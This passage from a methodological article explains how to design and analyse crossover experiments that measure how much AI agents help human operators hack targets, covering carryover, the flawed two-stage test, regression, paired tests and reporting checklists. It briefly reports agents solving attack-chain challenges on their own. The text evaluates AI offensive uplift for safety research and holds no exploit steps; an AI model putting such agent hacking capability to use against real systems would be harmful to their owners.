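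The challenges and their source code were public before some of the models finished training. Doria and colleagues say they can't rule out that the models were trained on them, though the scoring questions and the participants' answers were never public.

Measuring synergy also requires a team that uses the same agent that was tested alone, and nobody in the human study worked with any of these nine models. Comparing the participants' assisted scores with those of GPT-5.5 Pro would show how far AI had advanced since the human study, but not whether a person working with GPT-5.5 Pro would do better than GPT-5.5 Pro alone. A person might catch its remaining errors, or might slow it down and persuade it to abandon a correct answer.

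### A newer agent and an older team

RAND's agent study has the same mismatch. Sperisen and colleagues reused the three attack chains from RAND's human trial, whose participants had used chatbots from 2025. They ran Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, a program that lets a model run commands by itself. The agent solved every challenge for less than $20 in total, with instructions that contained no meaningful hacking knowledge.

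A person sometimes stepped in when a process got stuck, so the agent wasn't completely alone. Such minor help hardly matters when assessing the threat from novices, but researchers estimating synergy should automate it or count it as part of the team condition.

Every challenge was solvable, but RAND's summary gives no success rate over repeated runs, so it is unclear how reliably agents can solve them. An agent with a 70% chance of solving each of three chains would solve all three on the first try about a third of the time. At least one success also benefited from another model's earlier progress, so it wasn't a fresh attempt.

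Even a perfectly measured success rate for the 2026 agent wouldn't cure the mismatch with the 2025 teams, as these invented figures show.

| | Older AI | Newer AI |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 40 | 90 |
| Team | 50 | 93 |
| Team minus agent | 10 | 3 |

Subtracting the newer agent's 90% from the older team's 50% gives −40 points, although people improve the result with either AI. The error comes from the 50 points by which the agent itself improved:

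older team − newer agent = (older team − older agent) − (newer agent − older agent) = 10 − 50 = −40

RAND's comparison is still a good way to test whether a novice can now achieve more by handing the work to an agent than RAND's participants could with a chatbot.

A laboratory should finish the agent's solo runs while the version used by the teams is still available, so that both conditions test the same agent. Companies can change or withdraw hosted models, but a laboratory can keep a copy of a model whose parameters are public and run it again later. If a better agent appears after the experiment, the laboratory can reuse the results of operators who worked alone, as long as the targets and the type of operator stay the same. It needs new solo runs of the better agent, and new team attempts with it by operators who haven't seen the targets.

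## Analysing the results when carryover is possible

After the last session, the laboratory has two results for each of its 40 operators and a success rate for the agent alone. The invented dataset below shows, for each order, how many operators succeeded in both attempts, one or neither.

| Order | Both attempts | Only with the agent | Only alone | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo, then team (20) | 5 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
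| Team, then solo (20) | 7 | 3 | 3 | 7 |

Operators who began alone therefore succeeded 30% of the time alone and 60% with the agent. Those who began with the agent succeeded 50% of the time in both conditions. These are the rates expected in the earlier example if the true augmentation is 20 points, but an analyst can't determine the true augmentation from the data alone.

### Three estimates from one dataset

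For the crossover estimate, each operator scores +1 for succeeding only with the agent, −1 for succeeding only alone, and 0 otherwise. The average is (7 − 1)/20, or 30 points, among those who began alone, and (3 − 3)/20, or zero, among those who began with the agent. The mean of the two is 15 points. The scores have variances of 0.31 and 0.30, so:

standard error = ½ × √(0.31/20 + 0.30/20) = 0.087, or about 9 points

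The difference in the first-attempt comparison is 20 percentage points (50% minus 30%). It compares different people, so its standard error is √(0.25/20 + 0.21/20), or about 15 percentage points.

The carryover contrast compares the total number of successes per operator between those who began with the agent and those who began alone. Everyone makes one solo attempt and one team attempt, so the conditions and practice add the same amount to both groups' average totals, provided that practice helps both conditions equally. Any difference between the averages then comes from differential carryover or chance. Operators who began with the agent averaged 1.00 successes and those who began alone averaged 0.90. The totals have variances of 0.70 and 0.59, so the difference of 0.10 has a standard error of about 0.25.

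| Estimate | Points | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossover | 15 | 9 | −2 to 32 |
| First attempts only | 20 | 15 | −10 to 50 |
| Carryover contrast (cT − cS) | 10 | 25 | −40 to 60 |

The first-attempt comparison always equals the crossover estimate plus half of the carryover contrast (20 = 15 + 5). If we use the same data to correct the crossover estimate for carryover, we therefore get the first-attempt comparison again, with its larger error.

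The team's estimated lead over an agent that succeeds 40% of the time is 15 percentage points from the crossover and 10 from first attempts. The standard errors are about 8 and 11 points, respectively, if the agent's success rate is known almost exactly.

### What a non-significant carryover test means

A test of the carryover contrast gives p = 0.69, but the interval runs from −40 to 60 points, so the result is weak evidence that nothing carried over. The crossover would overstate augmentation by 20 points if the contrast were −40, and understate it by 30 if the contrast were 60.

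At the 10% significance level, the test would give a significant result only about 13% of the time with the 10-point difference built into the example, compared with 10% if there were no differential carryover. The two kinds of carryover would have to differ by 63 points for the test to have an 80% chance of a significant result. Having the same chance of detecting a 10-point difference would take about 1,600 operators.

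Researchers still cite non-significant tests as evidence that carryover was not a problem. *Design issues in crossover trials involving patients with Parkinson’s disease* reviewed 36 trials and found only six with any information suggesting that carryover was minimal. In four of these, the information was a non-significant test. *SmartWalkCoach* (2026) compares two versions of an AI walking assistant and takes the lack of a significant interaction between treatment and order as a sign that there was no carryover.

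### The two-stage procedure

In 1965, the statistician James Grizzle proposed using the carryover test to choose the analysis. The analyst uses the crossover estimate unless the test is significant, in which case they compare only the first attempts. Because the test has low power, Grizzle recommended running it at the 10% level. In the laboratory's data, the test is far from significant, so an analyst following this procedure would use the crossover estimate of 15 points.

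In 1989, Peter Freeman found that the whole sequence of tests produces too many false positives, even when there is no carryover. Statisticians had used this seemingly cautious procedure for over two decades.

Senn (2020), in *Testing Times*, illustrates the problem by simulating 1,000 trials of 24 patients each, in which the treatments were equally good and nothing carried over. A test at the 5% level should give a significant result in about 50 of them. The crossover test was significant in 50 trials and the first-period test in 53, but the two-stage procedure gave a significant result in 91. Among the 99 trials with a significant carryover test, the first-period comparison was significant in 48.

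The carryover test and the first-attempt comparison share data. Suppose the better hackers happen to begin with the agent. Their totals are higher, so the carryover test may be significant, in which case the two-stage procedure replaces the crossover comparison with the first-attempt comparison. Their first attempts are also better, and because they made those attempts with the agent, their skill is mistaken for an effect of the agent. The crossover comparison would have been unaffected, because it compares each operator with themselves. The two-stage procedure therefore drops it in just the cases where the groups are most likely to be unequal. Senn concludes that the carryover test mostly detects unlucky randomisation.

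If the variances are equal, the correlation between the carryover contrast and the first-attempt comparison is √((1 + r)/2). Senn used r = 0.7, which gives a correlation of 0.92, the value he observed. At the hacking example's r = 0.4, the correlation is 0.84. The procedure would then have a false-positive rate of about 8% overall and about 34% when the carryover test was significant.

Senn, who advises never using the procedure, later proposed a correction for people who insist on it. According to *Statistical Methods for Crossover Trials*, the correction multiplies the two significance levels, so the first-attempt test has to be significant at the 0.5% level instead of 5%. With the laboratory's standard error, that would require a difference of about 43 points.

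Senn (2022) complains in *Viewpoint* that he still encounters the two-stage procedure more than 30 years after Freeman's paper. *A double-blind placebo-controlled cross-over clinical trial of DONepezil In Posterior cortical atrophy* used a version of it separately for each outcome. Carryover was significant for a calculation test, so the researchers used only the first period for that outcome. They analysed two other tests as a normal crossover.

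### Stating how much carryover would change the conclusion

The laboratory should choose its main analysis before collecting data, and always report the first-attempt comparison next to it. With 40 operators, the main analysis would be the crossover estimate, because the crossover design was chosen for its precision. The laboratory should also state in advance what range of differential carryover it considers plausible, and report the result across that range.

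For augmentation, the calculation adds half of the assumed difference between cT and cS to the crossover estimate.

| Assumed cT − cS | Augmentation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 5 | −12 to 22 |
| −10 | 10 | −7 to 27 |
| 0 | 15 | −2 to 32 |
| 10 | 20 | 3 to 37 |
| 20 | 25 | 8 to 42 |

The estimate stays positive throughout. It would reach zero only if cT were 30 points below cS, which would mean operators came to rely heavily on the agent in a single attempt. The estimate is statistically significant if cT exceeds cS by more than about 4 points, and not otherwise. A reader who expects operators to copy the agent's techniques can therefore reasonably draw a stronger conclusion than one who expects them to rely on the agent.

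The laboratory should give reasons for the range it chooses. For instance, Liu and colleagues' findings on reliance make it hard to justify a range without negative values. The laboratory also should not narrow the range after seeing which values give a significant result.

Synergy requires a separate table because practice doesn't cancel in the comparison with the agent. The rows below vary how much better teams do on a second attempt than on a first (p + cS), and the columns vary the same difference for operators working alone (p + cT). The agent's rate is 40%.

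| Teams' improvement on second attempts | Solo success falls by 10 points | Solo success does not fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 15 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 20 | 0 | 5 |

In the right-hand column, the agent does at least as well as operators working alone, so only the improvement in teams affects synergy. In the left-hand column, operators working alone would have started at 45% and finished at 35%, which would make them the stronger partner on first attempts and lower the synergy. Synergy is zero or more throughout the table before any allowance for chance, but an improvement of 20 points removes most or all of it.

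Bayesian methods let the analyst weight a range of values for differential carryover by plausibility instead of listing them. Suppose the analyst uses a normal prior for differential carryover, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10 points. The laboratory's data then give an augmentation of about 16 points, with a standard deviation of 10. If the prior standard deviation is 25 points instead, the augmentation is about 17 points, with a standard deviation of 12. With no prior information about carryover, the result is the same as the first-attempt comparison, which *Statistical Methods for Crossover Trials* credits to Grieve in 1985.

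Freeman recommended Grieve's method as the only satisfactory one. In a comment on Senn's article, Grieve now agrees that the method has a major flaw, because it treats a treatment's effect and its carryover as unrelated. A treatment with a small effect is unlikely to have a large carryover. This argument is weaker for hacking, because an agent might add little to an expert's success that day, but the expert might learn a technique from it and keep using it.

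### The regression, and the terms it cannot separate

A regression can estimate all the influences on success together and handle unequal group sizes. A suitable model for each of the 80 attempts is:

success = baseline + condition + position + order + target + operator + chance

Condition is solo or team, and position is first or second. The order term accounts for any difference between the two groups, and the operator term accounts for differences in skill between people. With several target pairs, the model must also include a term for variation in the agent's benefit across targets.

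In the laboratory's data, the condition term is 15 points, which is the crossover estimate. But four success rates can support only four terms, and the baseline, condition and position are three of them. The fourth could be order, differential carryover or a change in the agent's benefit with practice. Each version below uses one of these and reproduces the rates of 30%, 60%, 50% and 50% exactly.

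| Explanation | Benefit of the agent | Effect of going second |
|---|---|---|
| The team-first operators are 5 points better | 15 | 15 |
| A team attempt carries over 10 points more than a solo one | 20 | 10, before the extra carryover |
| The agent helps less after practice | 20 on first attempts, 10 on second | 20 alone, 10 in a team |

No test can distinguish between them, because they all fit the data perfectly. In *Principled analysis of crossover designs*, Jiang and Ding (2025) prove more generally that with two attempts and two orders, the only unbiased linear estimator of the benefit on first attempts is the comparison of first attempts. The benefit on second attempts and the carryover effect have no such estimator unless the analyst adds assumptions.

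Even the first-attempt comparison assumes what Jiang and Ding call "no anticipation", meaning that a later condition doesn't affect earlier results. In this crossover, someone working alone in the morning can infer that they'll have the agent in the afternoon, and might save their effort for then. Paying participants for each target they compromise makes this less likely.

Two attempts per operator are also too few to show how the agent's benefit varies across operators or targets. Operators probably differ in how much the agent helps them, a problem that Senn and Hildebrand, in *Crossover trials, degrees of freedom, the carryover problem and its dual*, say has received little attention compared with carryover. Each operator provides only one difference between team and solo results, so the analyst can't separate a large personal benefit from chance. No operator attacks the same target twice,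 so testing whether the agent helps more on the server than on the web application requires comparing different people. That comparison has a standard error of about 25 points, as large as the carryover contrast's.

Jiang and Ding recommend a weighted least-squares regression in which the analyst expresses assumptions, such as no carryover, as restrictions on the coefficients. Its standard errors stay valid even when the model is wrong. For results coded as 0 and 1, it estimates effects in percentage points. Logistic regression, the usual alternative, estimates effects on the odds, and equal effects on the odds can differ in percentage points. For example, practice that doubles the odds of success raises a 10% success rate by 8 points and a 50% rate by 17. A logistic model that assumes no carryover therefore still allows practice to help one condition more than the other in percentage points,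 and its estimates need converting to percentage points.

When some operators miss their second attempt, a model with an operator term can still use their first attempts. Dwan, Li and colleagues (2019), in *CONSORT 2010 statement*, explain that this is valid if whether a result is missing depends only on the order and the results already recorded. An operator who leaves because they failed their first attempt meets that condition, but one who leaves because they dread working without the agent may not.

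### What a third attempt adds

A third attempt, on a third target, gives the analyst more to work with. In one version, half of the operators work solo, team, team and the other half team, solo, solo. For each position, the analyst subtracts the second group's success rate from the first group's, which removes practice. If the three gaps are g1, g2 and g3, then:

augmentation = (g2 + g3 − 2g1)/4

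differential carryover = (g3 − g2)/2

Both formulas compare each operator with themselves, so a stable difference in skill between the groups cancels out. With 40 operators, s = 0.5 and r = 0.4, the standard error of the carryover estimate is about 9 points, down from 26 with two attempts. The augmentation estimate, now adjusted for carryover, has a standard error of 7.5 points, half that of the first-attempt comparison.

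The gain depends on assumptions about carryover. The next table shows the formulas' results when true augmentation is 20 points and carryover from a team attempt is 10 points greater than from a solo one.

| How carryover behaves | Estimated augmentation | Estimated carryover |
|---|---|---|
| Affects only the next attempt, in either condition | 20 | 10 |
| Affects every later attempt, in either condition | 17.5 | 5 |
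| Affects only the next attempt, and only if it is solo | 17.5 | 5 |
| Affects every later solo attempt | 15 | 0 |

The last row is the most worrying because it may be the most realistic. An operator who copies a technique from the agent keeps it, and it helps most when the agent isn't there. Ignoring practice effects, the first group's success rates are 30%, 50% and 50%, and the second group's are 50%, 40% and 40%. The gaps (first group minus second) are −20, 10 and 10 percentage points, so the design yields a carryover estimate of zero and the same wrong answer as two attempts would.

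*Statistical Methods for Crossover Trials* warns that the usual model, in which carryover lasts for one period and is the same whichever condition follows, is often inadequate. Jiang and Ding list learning and adaptation among the reasons carryover may last longer. Their results also cover the four-order design, which adds the orders solo-solo and team-team and lets the analyst estimate carryover into each condition without the usual model's assumptions. That design needs far more operators, so a third attempt is most useful as a check on carryover that fades, such as fatigue.

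### Paired successes

An analysis of successes and failures has to keep each operator's two results together. The laboratory's teams succeeded in 22 of 40 attempts, and its operators working alone succeeded in 16 of 40. Treating the 80 results as if they came from 80 different people gives the difference in success rates a standard error of 11 percentage points instead of 9. Basque and colleagues analysed their crossover in this way, and Biolo and colleagues plan to do so for some of their pass rates.

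Dwan and colleagues list several tests for paired results. McNemar's test uses only the 14 operators who succeeded in only one of their two attempts. Ten of them succeeded with the agent and four alone, which gives p = 0.18, but the test doesn't account for the order of the attempts and so doesn't adjust for practice. The Mainland-Gart test does adjust for practice, by comparing how often those 14 operators succeeded in the first or second attempt between the two orders, and gives p = 0.24. Prescott's test also includes the operators who succeeded twice or not at all, and gives p of about 0.10.

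The tests give different results because the sample is small, so the laboratory should name the one it will use in its plan. Prescott's test suits this design because it accounts for practice effects and uses every participant's data. Like the other tests, however, it does not correct for differential carryover.

### Attempts cut off by a time limit

An attempt that fails after four hours shows only that the operator needed longer than four hours. Leaving out such attempts limits the comparison to operators who finished. Recording them as taking four hours makes slow operators look faster than they are, which usually understates the difference between the conditions.

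Survival analysis uses both the attempts that succeed and those that end without success. It estimates the rate at which people who haven't yet broken in do so. If that rate is constant, and 30% of operators alone and 50% of teams succeed within four hours, teams break in at 1.9 times the rate of operators alone. A Cox model estimates this ratio without assuming a constant rate, and a "frailty" term accounts for each person appearing twice in the data. Biolo and colleagues plan a model of this kind.

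Because ratios are hard to turn into decisions, the laboratory can also report the average time spent up to the four-hour limit, counting each failure as four hours and labelling the figure accordingly. With constant rates, this average would be 3 hours 22 minutes alone and 2 hours 53 minutes with the agent.

It is better to record operators who give up as not having succeeded by the time limit. Someone who stops after two hours probably had a poor chance of succeeding, so assuming they would have done as well as those who continued would make the condition in which more people quit look better than it was. The clock should stop when the operator submits the flag. Biolo and colleagues measure the time to a participant's last working submission, so a fast but faulty repair counts as fast.

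### What command logs can reveal

Analysts should use evidence from the sessions to choose the range for carryover. Basque and colleagues recorded actions as small as clicks and renamed functions over 109 hours of work, and Biolo and colleagues' system logs every run of the visible tests. A hacking laboratory can similarly record each command, its time, and whether the operator or the agent issued it.

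Before looking at the results, the analyst should list techniques by type, such as a systematic order for checking services. Reviewers who don't know the order of conditions can then mark where each technique appears. It is useful to compare second solo attempts with first solo attempts because random assignment decided whether each participant worked solo first or second.

Suppose that 3 of the 20 operators who began alone used a certain technique in their solo attempt, compared with 11 of the 20 who had already worked with the agent. This would be good evidence that operators learned the technique in the team attempt or through practice. If the 11 had also seen the agent use it earlier that day, copying would be the more likely explanation.

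The logs still don't show how many successes the technique caused. If 4 of the 11 broke in by using it, anywhere from none to all of those 4 might have found another way in without it. In that case, this kind of copying added between zero and 20 percentage points to the success rate on second solo attempts. Comparing the success rates of people who copied and people who didn't won't narrow the range, because better hackers may be quicker to copy.

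Other kinds of carryover leave little trace in the logs. An operator may have learned which ideas to abandon early, and the only sign would be the absence of some commands. Reliance on the agent might cause long pauses or an early exit, but so would fatigue. Evidence in the logs can be a reason to extend the range in the sensitivity table, for example to 20 points, but it can't replace the table.

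### How well researchers analyse and report crossovers

The most relevant precedent comes from software engineering, where experiments often give the same programmers two tools or methods in turn. Vegas, Apa and Juristo reviewed 38 such studies and found that none dealt with carryover in the analysis. In their guidelines, they recommend using regression models with terms for period, order and participant, and paying attention to carryover.

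*Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* later examined 67 experiments whose reports cited those guidelines. The median experiment had 21 participants. Researchers modelled carryover in only 2 experiments, tested it separately in 6, and mentioned it as a limitation in 17. Across four threats (practice or exhaustion, order, differences between participants, and carryover), they did not address the threat at all in 47% of cases. None of the 67 analyses followed the guidelines in full even though the reports cited them, so other experiments may well do worse.

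The figure of 2 in 67 is weaker evidence of poor analysis than it seems, because adding a carryover term to a two-order design leaves only the comparison of first attempts. A careful researcher could reasonably omit the term and discuss the risk of carryover instead. It is more concerning that some researchers dismissed a threat as negligible because they had used a crossover. When the threat is carryover, this is the mistake Poulton and Freeman criticised in the 1960s.

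Medicine has a formal reporting standard. CONSORT is a checklist of 25 items for randomised trials, and Dwan and colleagues adapted 14 of them for crossovers. The most useful ones for a hacking experiment are these:

| Part of the report | What to include |
|---|---|
| Design | Why the study used a crossover, the length of each attempt and break, and why carryover should be small |
| Sample size | The variation within participants that the calculation assumed |
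| Participants | How many started, finished and entered the analysis, by order and attempt, with reasons for leaving |
| Main result | An estimate based on each person's own difference, with a confidence interval |
| Results by attempt | The outcome for each condition in each position |
| Successes and failures | A table showing who succeeded in both conditions, one or neither |

Dwan and colleagues recommend reporting the correlation between participants' two results, which would help other laboratories plan their sample sizes. They advise against testing for carryover. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, a related standard, recommends a diagram for designs with more than two periods or conditions.

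The most important item to report here is the results by attempt, because a reader can work out the first-attempt comparison from the four success rates. Many reports omit results by attempt. Dwan and colleagues cite a survey of 54 late-stage drug trials, 44 of which gave the main outcome by treatment.

Under CONSORT, researchers should justify the assumption that carryover is negligible, but they need not show how the results would change if it were wrong. CONSORT also does not cover conditions without human participants, so a hacking study should also report the agent's version, tools, limits and number of runs, and its success rate on each target.

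### A checklist for judging a published study

1. Does the study include all three conditions, with the same version of the agent working alone and in the team? If not, it cannot measure synergy.
2. Did the researchers assign the order at random? If everyone worked alone first, subtract a plausible practice effect before believing any gain.
3. Did operators attack different targets with different weaknesses, and did each target appear equally often in each condition and position?
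4. Does the report give the success rate for each order and attempt? Use the first attempts to calculate augmentation and the team's lead over the agent.
5. Does the analysis compare each operator with themselves? If it treats the two attempts as separate people, its interval for augmentation is probably too wide.
6. Did the researchers choose the main analysis in advance? Be suspicious if they dropped the second attempts after a significant carryover test.
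7. What supports the claim that carryover was small? A non-significant test from a few dozen operators is worth very little. A confidence interval, evidence from logs or operators' long experience with the agent is worth more.
8. How large would differential carryover have to be to reverse the conclusion? Half of it enters the augmentation estimate.
9. Does the synergy estimate allow for practice?
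10. How many operators left each group, at what stage, and had they just failed?
11. If the study reports speed, does it include the attempts that ran out of time?
12. How many targets were there, and does the conclusion go beyond them?
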